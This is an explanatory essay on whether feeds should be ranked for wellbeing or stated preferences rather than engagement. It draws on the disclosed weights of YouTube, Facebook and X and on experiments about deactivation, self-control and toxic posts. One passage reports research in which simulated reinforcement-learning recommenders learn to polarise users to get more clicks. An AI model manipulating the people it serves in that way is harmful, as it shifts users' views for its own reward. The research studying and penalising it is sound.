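# Should recommender systems be required to optimise for wellbeing or stated preferences over engagement?

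## How does a feed decide what to show, and why is engagement the usual target?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. On social media, the list it produces is called the feed. Most large platforms order the feed by predicting whether each user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. These measured behaviours are together called engagement. Critics argue that ranking for engagement serves people badly, and some want the law to make platforms rank for users' wellbeing, or for what users say they want. Platforms answer that engagement is the best evidence of what people want. Much of this dispute depends on how the ranking works.

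### From candidates to a ranked feed

No system can score every post on a platform for every user, so a feed first narrows the posts to a smaller set of candidates. In 2023, Twitter said its system selected about 1,500 candidates, which a neural network with some 48 million parameters (adjustable numbers) then scored. X, as Twitter is now called, still works in this order. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code that X published in August 2026, the system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows 35. It keeps 15 extra because a later check removes some posts.

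The network does not estimate anything like "relevance". For each post it estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of a list of actions. Engineers attach a weight to every action, and the system adds up the products:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Higher scores go higher in the feed. The probabilities come from records of past behaviour. The weights come from people at the company.

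An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a company's feed scores each post as P(like) + 10 × P(reply). A calm post with a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply scores 0.20. An insulting post with a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply scores 0.54. The insulting post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. This happens because someone at the company decided to count a reply ten times as much as a like, even though nobody there decided to promote insults.

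Now suppose the company also asks a sample of users whether they want to see posts like these, and trains a model to predict everyone else's answers on a scale from −1 to +1. The model predicts +0.5 for the calm post and −0.2 for the insulting one. Adding these predictions to the earlier scores of 0.20 and 0.54 puts the calm post ahead, 0.70 to 0.34. But the result depends on how much weight the survey gets. If that weight is w, the calm post leads only when 0.20 + 0.5w > 0.54 − 0.2w, which means w must exceed roughly 0.49. So a platform could truthfully announce that it uses surveys in ranking and still give them too little weight to change the order.

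Real systems adjust each post's summed score afterwards. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that on X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. A further step gives up some score for variety, so that near-duplicates do not fill the page. These rules reflect judgements about what makes a good feed, which were not derived from users' clicks.

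### Three things a feed could aim at

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) use the term engagement-based ranking for systems of this kind. They observe that such systems treat engagement as revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose or do. If someone replies to a post, the system counts the reply as a sign that they wanted to see it.

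A stated preference is what a person says they want, for example in a survey or through a feed setting. Stated preferences are not always clearly distinct from engagement. A platform measures taps on "not interested" like any other behaviour, but people tap it to tell the platform what they don't want to see.

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes, and researchers usually measure it by reported happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a synthesis whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, Stray, Halevy and colleagues call it an umbrella term for a wide variety of measures. They also warn that entertaining content may satisfy a short-term need when more informative content would have done more good later. Wellbeing can therefore diverge from both engagement and stated preferences. Someone who watches comedy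 clips until two in the morning produces a lot of engagement and may sincerely rate every clip five stars, but may still be worse off for the lost sleep.

Engagement, stated preferences and wellbeing also differ in how easily they fit the ranking formula. A like or a survey answer about a post is a response to that post at one moment, so the platform can predict its probability and multiply it by a weight. Life satisfaction describes a person over months, so there is no obvious probability to weight for each post. To rank for wellbeing, a platform would have to find a quicker signal that stands in for it, or compare whole ranking formulas in long experiments.

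Engagement is the usual target partly because every session produces fresh data, at no cost and without anyone having to answer a question. The other reason is money. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Platforms would have these reasons to use engagement even if it were a bad guide to what people want, though neither reason shows that it is.

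### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube has changed its target more openly than most platforms. Its early recommendations relied on clicks and views, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails because a viewer who clicked and left at once still counted as a success. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering executive in charge of recommendations, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted the loss and made watch time a company-wide goal, with a target of a billion hours a day, which it reached in 2016.

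Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people can watch something for an hour and regret it. Goodrow's answer was "valued watch time". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as valued only if they give four or five. Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has to predict the rest, and holds some real answers back to check the predictions. Valued watch time is a real version of the survey term in the invented example.

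*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao, Hong and colleagues at Google, describes YouTube's ranker in more technical detail. The ranker predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers manually tune the weights that combine these predictions. YouTube has not published the weights, so outsiders know that satisfaction has some influence but not whether it is enough to change the order of a feed.

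### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family, over news and viral video. He justified the change on grounds of wellbeing, citing research that connecting with people does more good than passive scrolling, and expected people to spend less time on the site. But a ranking system needs a measurable target, and Facebook used comments, reactions and reshares.

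The weights became public in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* began its Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in one of the articles, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), that a like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned thirty. Multipliers then raised or lowered the total according to how close the two people were. The documents also showed a less idealistic motive. Comments and original posts had been declining through 2017, and the company wanted to reverse the decline.

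Facebook's researchers warned that the formula was going wrong. According to one internal memo, misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new formula had pushed them towards attacks; the social media team of one Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. By then the company was defending its measure of "meaningful social interactions" as a goal in itself. When staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to set off long chains of resharing, Zuckerberg accepted the change for civic and health content but, according to an internal note, would not extend it if that reduced the measure much.

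The clearest case is Facebook's anger emoji, whose weight in the feed's ranking fell from five likes in 2017 to zero in September 2020, as Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *The Washington Post*'s *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021). Facebook's data scientists had found in 2019 that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. After the cut, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not fall.

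The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, disputed this account. It had made its fullest argument months before the leak, in *You and the Algorithm* (2021), an essay by Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs. Clegg compared the feed to a dinner that one partner shops for and the other cooks, because users choose their friends, groups and pages and Facebook builds the feed from those choices. He added that the company gains nothing from rage, since advertisers do not want to appear next to it and people who feel bad stop coming back, and that Facebook had accepted a drop of 50 million hours a day in time spent around the 2018 change. After the leak, a spokesperson said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

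Clegg's argument about advertisers is a good answer to the charge that Facebook wanted people angry. But the internal researchers had charged that a formula written for another purpose was producing anger anyway. The emoji episode supports Clegg's claim that the business does not depend on outrage. It also makes the three years Facebook took to cut the angry emoji's weight to zero harder to excuse.

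### Twitter and X: the weights in public

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published part of its ranking code and a list of weights, the first such list from any major platform. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the weights mattered more than the code. Outsiders still could not work out why a particular tweet had spread, because they needed the trained models, which Twitter could not release without exposing users' data.

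Accounts of Twitter's published weights differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, repeats a reading from the day of the release that made a reply worth 27 retweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, gives half that, with a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Narayanan noticed that Twitter had already edited the file once, which probably explains the difference.

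X's disclosures were patchy over the next two and a half years. ernests's *Reference & Glossary* mentions a further code release in September 2025. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* records that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised a new release within a week and updates every four weeks after that. X's engineers announced the release on 20 January. They had rebuilt the ranker around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, taken from the Grok-1 model of Musk's AI company xAI. The accompanying notes, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, still describe the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. The values of the weights were missing from this release and from the 15 May release, which helloai examined in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

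They arrived in mid-August 2026. X published its weights with a much larger body of code, and its product chief Keith Coleman told TechCrunch, in a report that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relays, that outsiders could now run some of the systems themselves. Social Media Today lists the main values, following Business Insider's reading of the code. Beside the 2023 weights they look like this:

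| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | none | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one term with mute and block) | −43 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the report weight, 234, multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Many people divided 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The report weight is large because reports are rare, and a smaller weight would barely affect the score. A predicted report probability of one in a thousand lowers a post's score by 0.234 points.

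X happens to weight a reply ten times as heavily as a like, the same ratio as in the invented example. With X's real weights, the calm post would score 0.10 and the insulting one 0.27. But if the model also predicted a 0.4% chance that the user would tap "not interested" on the insulting post, and no chance for the calm one, the two would score the same. A formula built from engagement can therefore strongly penalise posts that users don't want to see, provided that people use the button and the model learns from it.

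X has kept adjusting that penalty. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that it had grown to −55.72 by about the end of November 2026. But Mick also gives a like a weight of 0.708, so the penalty was equivalent to about 79 likes, down from about 86 in August. He reports that X also checks for labels on posts that fish for replies. These labels are meant to remove the posts' reply points, but Mick could not confirm that the last switch was on.

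Passive attention has also become more important in ranking. In 2023 Narayanan was glad to find no sign that Twitter predicted whether users would pause over a tweet, because ranking on such reflexes amplifies what people cannot help staring at. Milli and colleagues, however, list lingering for at least two minutes among the behaviours Twitter predicted. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second of viewing 0.004 points, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October Musk described work on better predictions of viewing time and of whether people read a post to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X has not explained how much the new predictions will count. Finishing a post is probably a better sign of interest than pausing over it, much as watch time was a better sign than a click, but it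 is still a measure of behaviour.

The public code may not fully match the running system. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, researchers at the German media institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, because the Grok model's role in ranking remained unclear.

### "Time Well Spent" and the problem of self-control

The best-known popular critique of engagement came from Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google. In 2013 he circulated a slide deck there on respecting users' attention. He later campaigned under the slogan "Time Well Spent" and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018. In *How Technology Is Hijacking Your Mind* (2016), he compared checking a phone to pulling the lever of a slot machine, which people keep doing because the reward is unpredictable. Endless feeds and autoplaying videos remove the moments when someone might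 decide to stop.

A person may resolve in the morning to read less gossip and then click on gossip at midnight, but the platform records only the click. A model trained on millions of such clicks becomes good at predicting lapses, and the ranking formula then shows users more of the content that prompts them. If Harris is right, these clicks reveal a real preference, but one that users have when their self-control is weakest.

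Zuckerberg borrowed the slogan in the January 2018 post that announced meaningful social interactions, which shows how easily a company can adopt the complaint and keep a behavioural target. Several of Harris's examples also have nothing to do with ranking. Endless scroll and autoplay would work just as well on a perfectly ranked feed, and a law that changed only the ranking target would leave both in place.

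### The feed as a poor proxy

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, see the same history as an early example of their problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that designers cannot write down everything people care about, so they pick a measurable stand-in, and a system that optimises the stand-in hard enough will sacrifice whatever it leaves out. Facebook's 2018 change fits this argument well, since the company wanted meaningful contact but measured it by counting comments, which led to quarrels.

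Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes recent evidence for the gap on X. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users on 19 basic values and compared the answers with the posts in each user's two feeds. X was more likely to boost posts into the ranked feed if they clashed with a user's values than if they matched them. "Engagement is easy to measure," Epstein said, and platforms act as if it equalled values. A clash does not prove that a user would rather not have seen the post, since people sometimes want to know what the other side thinks.

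The analogy with misaligned AI is imperfect because Russell's problem concerns systems that fail the people who built them. An engagement ranker that sells more advertising does what its owner asked, though it may fail its users. Better proxies would help a company that is trying to serve its users and cannot measure whether it does, but they would do little to change a company that is content with the results.

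Russell goes further and claims that a system rewarded for clicks will learn to change its users, because predictable users click more. If the model can predict only that a user has an even chance of clicking on any post, it will average one click for every two posts. If the user reliably clicks on one kind of post, the model can fill the feed with that kind and get a click nearly every time. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable in this way, so the system gets more clicks by moving people towards the extremes.

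For a feed to make people more predictable by design, it must be able to give up a click today for more clicks next month. X's published formula can't do this, because it scores each post only on what the user is likely to do with that post. Some systems do look further ahead. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which can reward a choice for its later consequences. Even when the ranker doesn't look ahead, its engineers compare versions by how many users come back, so they could choose a version that happened to make people more predictable without noticing why it did better.

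Simulations support Russell's argument. Evans and Kasirzadeh, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), trained a simple learning algorithm on artificial users, and it learned to polarise them early to get more clicks later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, got a similar result in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), and showed that a penalty for shifting preferences could reduce the effect. But the researchers designed both simulations so that what users see changes what they like. The results show that a system would exploit such an effect if it existed, but not how large the effect is in real people.

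Evidence from real people is thinner and mixed. The YouTube studies that Milli and colleagues review found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them were looking for such content. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users. It found that switching on the ranked feed may move opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift persisted after people returned to a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first). So a feed can apparently change its users in a lasting way, which is half of Russell's claim. The experiment measured opinions, so it did not test the other half, that the change makes users easier to predict. Testing that would require assigning people at random to a ranked or a chronological feed for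 some months, training the same prediction model on each group, and checking whether it predicted the ranked-feed group better.

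## Does engagement show what users want, or what is good for them?

Platforms defend engagement with a principle economists often use, that people's choices show what they want. Nobody has to open a feed, yet people repeatedly open ranked ones. In Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, users with the ranked feed spent more time on the site than users with the chronological one. Surveys look weaker as evidence because few people answer them, those who do may not be typical, and respondents have a reason to say they want news and leave out gossip. A company or regulator that overrides users' choices must also decide which of their wishes to count instead.

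Ranking by behaviour can also bring measurable gains. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov studied a large online retailer's randomised test of personalised product rankings against a uniform list of bestsellers. Shoppers who saw the personalised rankings searched more and bought more. The researchers then modelled how people search and inferred the retailer's aims from its rankings. The retailer gave some weight to its own profit, but personalisation still substantially raised consumer surplus, the value that shoppers get beyond what they pay. Uğurel and Yabe note in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) that the gains were uneven.

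This argument works better for shops than for feeds, though. Shoppers pay for each item and have a moment to think before they buy, whereas people using a feed pay nothing per post, and the next video often starts before they have chosen it.

### What users said about Twitter's ranked feed

Milli and colleagues tested the argument by asking users about the posts that the ranking had picked for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of each person's ranked feed without showing them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts, about twenty each, in random order. They said which emotions the author was expressing, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they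 also said how partisan and how hostile the post was, and whether it made them think better or worse of each side.

The table shows how posts from the ranked feed differed from posts in the chronological one. Differences are given in standard deviations (SD) so that they can be compared across measures. By convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

| Measure | All posts | Political posts only |
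|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed's political posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 SD, and they lowered readers' opinion of their opponents by 0.17 SD. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, since a company that wants people to come back should want them in a good mood. When the researchers had GPT-4 judge the posts' emotions and hostility from the text alone, they found the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on readers being unusually sensitive.

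These answers give the platforms some support, because users preferred the ranked feed's posts overall. But the preference was tiny, and on politics they preferred the posts from the chronological feed. A ranker that counts angry replies as interest would produce this pattern.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so posts. A post scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the feed, with ties broken at random. This feed contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's ranking. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer posts by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking posts by stated preference may therefore show people less from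 their political opponents without reducing the hostility they see towards those opponents.

A small change, breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts, avoided much of this. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores. If a user says yes to fourteen posts, for example, chance would otherwise decide which ten appear. With the change, hostile posts became much rarer, and posts from the user's own side did not crowd out the rest. The ranking still followed users' stated preferences, although the preference for civility came from the researchers.

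The re-ranking was exploratory and drew on a small pool of posts, whereas a platform could choose from thousands. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the pool, so it may have contained few civil posts from political opponents. Participants came from an online crowd-work site. They were younger than the Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and leaned more towards the Democrats.

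The audit also measured effects only at single moments. If ranking angry posts higher leads people to write angrier posts, those posts also appear in chronological feeds, and the comparison understates the effect. But a reader's irritation with the other side may fade within the hour, so the audit could overstate the lasting effect. X has since rebuilt its ranker, so the exact effect sizes apply to the 2023 system.

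### Limits that people set for themselves

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) offers evidence from behaviour rather than from survey answers, which a platform could dismiss as only words. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could also use it to set daily limits for themselves. A limit took effect the next day and blocked the chosen app once the time ran out. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 89% of those offered the feature used it, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they could stop whenever they wanted.

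In a second treatment, participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that using them is partly a habit.

The economists used both results in a model of habit and temptation. They estimate that participants would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on social media, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction varied widely: it was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

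By the same model, poor self-control accounts for less than a third of use. People can also overuse something they value. Allcott and colleagues put the annual loss from overuse at about $20 billion across American users, while estimates of consumer surplus for individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

The experiment does weaken the idea that behaviour reveals a single preference. Someone who sets a time limit one day and scrolls at midnight the next has made two conflicting choices. A company that trains its ranker on the scrolling and ignores the limit has decided to favour the second choice over the first.

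The 31% is a rough figure. It includes time in web browsers, much of which has nothing to do with feeds. Participants set their limits in a guided exercise, and a setting deep in a menu, with no prompt to use it, would probably have had less effect. Short videos have also become much more common since 2020. The experiment measured how long people used the apps but did not vary how the feeds ranked posts.

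### Users who would prefer that nobody used the platform

Someone with perfect self-control may still use an app they dislike because everyone else is on it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) looked for this among more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage serious answers, they told students that a randomly drawn offer might be carried out. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. Economists usually treat such sums as the value of a product to its users.

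The researchers then changed the offer so that all participants at the same university would deactivate together. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 to make this happen, and Instagram users would pay $6. Including students who did not use the apps raised these averages to $43 and $9. When the researchers asked users who felt this way why they stayed, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

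A student can therefore reasonably open TikTok every day and also pay to have it removed for everyone. Engagement data record only the daily use, because no user can remove the platform for everyone alone.

The students' answers were less consistent than the averages suggest. In the campus-wide offer, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% put a negative value on the app, but 57% said they would prefer a world without it. A shared month off is less drastic than abolition, which might explain the TikTok gap but not the Instagram one. This inconsistency supports the platforms' complaint that stated preferences depend on how someone asks.

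It is also unclear how much a new ranking target would help, since the pressure to use a platform comes from other people using it. Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting the platform and algorithm features that make people afraid of being left out. They studied only students, who are heavy users and probably feel that fear more than most people.

### Do people feel better when they leave?

Engagement can be a poor guide to wellbeing, because people may feel better after giving up an app they use every day. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a randomly chosen group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and became less polarised, and their reported wellbeing rose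 by 0.09 SD. Afterwards they kept using Facebook less and put a lower money value on it, so their earlier valuation may have partly reflected habit or overestimating how much they would miss it.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), a far larger follow-up, found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The longer break improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.041 on Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

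An effect of 0.060 SD would move a typical Facebook user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. It is roughly 22% of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them, so the experiment provides little evidence about what less screen time would do. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. Participants also had to be willing to leave for $25 a week, which excluded the people who valued the platforms most.

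Neither experiment changed the ranking, so people who felt better without Facebook may have been tired of how it ordered posts, of other people's holiday photographs, or of having one more thing to check. But daily users of these platforms felt, if anything, slightly better without them, which makes it hard to treat daily use as proof of benefit.

### Hiding toxic posts

Two other experiments left people on the platforms and changed what they saw. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from half of them. It counted text as toxic if a model predicted that at least 30% of readers would find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. This removed 7% of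 the posts and comments the group would have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 9%, and the number of adverts they saw there fell by 27%. They spent more time on other sites such as Reddit, and their own posts became less toxic.

The researchers argue that lower use does not show that the filter made people worse off, because a user may dislike coming across an insulting post and still be unable to resist reading the comments. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again. People seemed to want more if the post was hateful, but not if it was merely foul-mouthed. Toxic posts clearly attract clicks, but the evidence that they leave readers worse off is weak.

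A later experiment suggests that toxic posts may even do some good. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar filter to hide them on Facebook, X and Reddit for 664 desktop users, and measured symptoms of anxiety and depression with standard questionnaires. After six weeks, symptoms in the filtered group had worsened by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the others, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms had risen by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts at the same rate had no such effect.

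The filtered group also became lonelier, by 0.34 SD. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big creators or organisations, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit. The researchers attribute the loneliness to the filter removing friends' and allies' quarrels along with the abuse, which took away some of the feeling of being in company.

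Together, the two experiments pose a problem for critics of engagement. Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement in the first and worsened mental health in the second, so in this case higher engagement may have gone with better mental health. One study of 664 desktop users is not enough to establish that, and the filter did not account for what each person would have wanted to hide. But an engineer told to rank for wellbeing would probably have started by removing toxic posts, which might have made users more anxious.

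### The psychologists' dispute

The best-known argument about harm concerns adolescents, whereas the deactivation and self-control experiments covered adults. Jean Twenge's *iGen* (2017) and Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blame smartphones and social media for the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers, especially girls, since the early 2010s. Their main evidence is that mental health worsened as the technology spread. Such trends can reflect changes that affect a whole generation, but they cannot separate the effects of social media from those of everything else that changed in the same years.

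Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski compared individuals instead, using surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019). They found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. In reply, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues analysed social media separately from other screen use, and girls separately from boys, and found considerably stronger links in 2022. Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, objected that such links may arise because young people who are already struggling use these platforms more, or differently.

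Comparing heavy users with light users can't detect a harm that affects both. If Instagram changes how a whole school socialises, a pupil who rarely opens it is affected too. Bursztyn and colleagues found harm to non-users, which makes this a practical concern. Deactivation experiments have the same gap, because each participant leaves the platform while their peers stay. Correlations can also mislead. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to the data they had collected around the 2020 election, the results differed from the experimental estimates in unpredictable directions.

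Some of the better causal evidence comes from a 2022 study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, which found that Facebook's spread across American colleges from 2004 worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This supports Haidt and Twenge's view that social media harms mental health, but it doesn't show that ranking does, because Facebook had no news feed in the years studied.

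Recent reviews have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues published a consensus statement based on the views of more than 120 researchers. Nearly all agreed that smartphone and social media use is associated with attention problems and addictive behaviour, and that the evidence for remedies such as age limits and school bans is still preliminary. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Addictive online design* (November 2026), reviews the features that hold users' attention, the psychology behind them and the effectiveness of policy measures. It describes the risks to users' wellbeing as "potential" and reports gaps and points of debate in the evidence.

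## Do feeds ranked by other goals serve people better?

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, has argued for years that platforms could rank for more than engagement, and has since tested the idea on thousands of people. His 2020 paper with Adler and Hadfield-Menell, *What are you optimizing for?*, describes cases in which companies had already changed a recommender system to serve some value. The cases followed a common pattern. After someone notices a problem, such as clickbait, the company has people label examples and trains a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) on the labels. Engineers then use the classifier to move items up or down the feed.

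The method has reduced clickbait, but it handles one problem at a time, often after the problem has spread, and it favours problems that engineers and their friends notice. Fixes can also create new problems. Ranking for time spent instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but make a site harder to leave. Stray and his co-authors wanted users involved earlier. They pointed to a volunteer food-delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how to match deliveries, and participants found the result fairer. But the participants all wanted the food to arrive, and it is much less clear what goal billions of social network users share.

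In the later synthesis *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues asked which values a feed should serve. They merged several existing lists of values, had about 40 members of a non-profit partnership rate the results, and grouped their discussion under usefulness, wellbeing, legal and human rights, public discourse and safety. They suggest ways to measure each value, mostly borrowed from social science, but list the question of who should decide when values conflict as an open problem. In one of their examples, a user wants dieting videos but behaves in ways that suggest an eating disorder. Protecting that user's wellbeing would probably mean overriding their stated preference and not showing the videos.

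### Surveys, quality ratings and retention

Many platforms already use other signals alongside engagement in their rankings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines what 18 people, most of them from large platforms, were willing to share at a day-long workshop with evidence from leaked documents and published research.

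Five of the seven platforms represented there used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" As on YouTube, a model learns from the few answers and predicts the rest. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, and so explained about 4% of the variation. A platform that ranks for stated preferences is therefore relying on weak guesses at them, though these can still be useful over thousands of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

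Survey answers also depend on the question. Cunningham and colleagues report that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible choice, but it means the company had already decided which answers it wanted when it chose the question.

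Quality ratings score a post without regard to who sees it. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing many quality rules from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active than everyone else after two years. Platforms usually test a change for a week or two before launching it, and a test that short would have favoured the wrong feed in both cases.

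Results like these have led companies to track retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Retention is a better guide than clicks to whether a feed has worn people out. But it still measures behaviour, and people may return out of habit, since Allcott and colleagues found that social media use is partly habitual.

Wellbeing is much harder to change. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Zuckerberg had justified Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking as a way to improve wellbeing. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare it with the previous ranking, and found no difference in general wellbeing after six months.

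Small effects also take large experiments to detect. A simple experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01 SD. Only the largest platforms could choose between ranking formulas this way. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". It said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but not raise their general wellbeing.

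### Inferring value from behaviour

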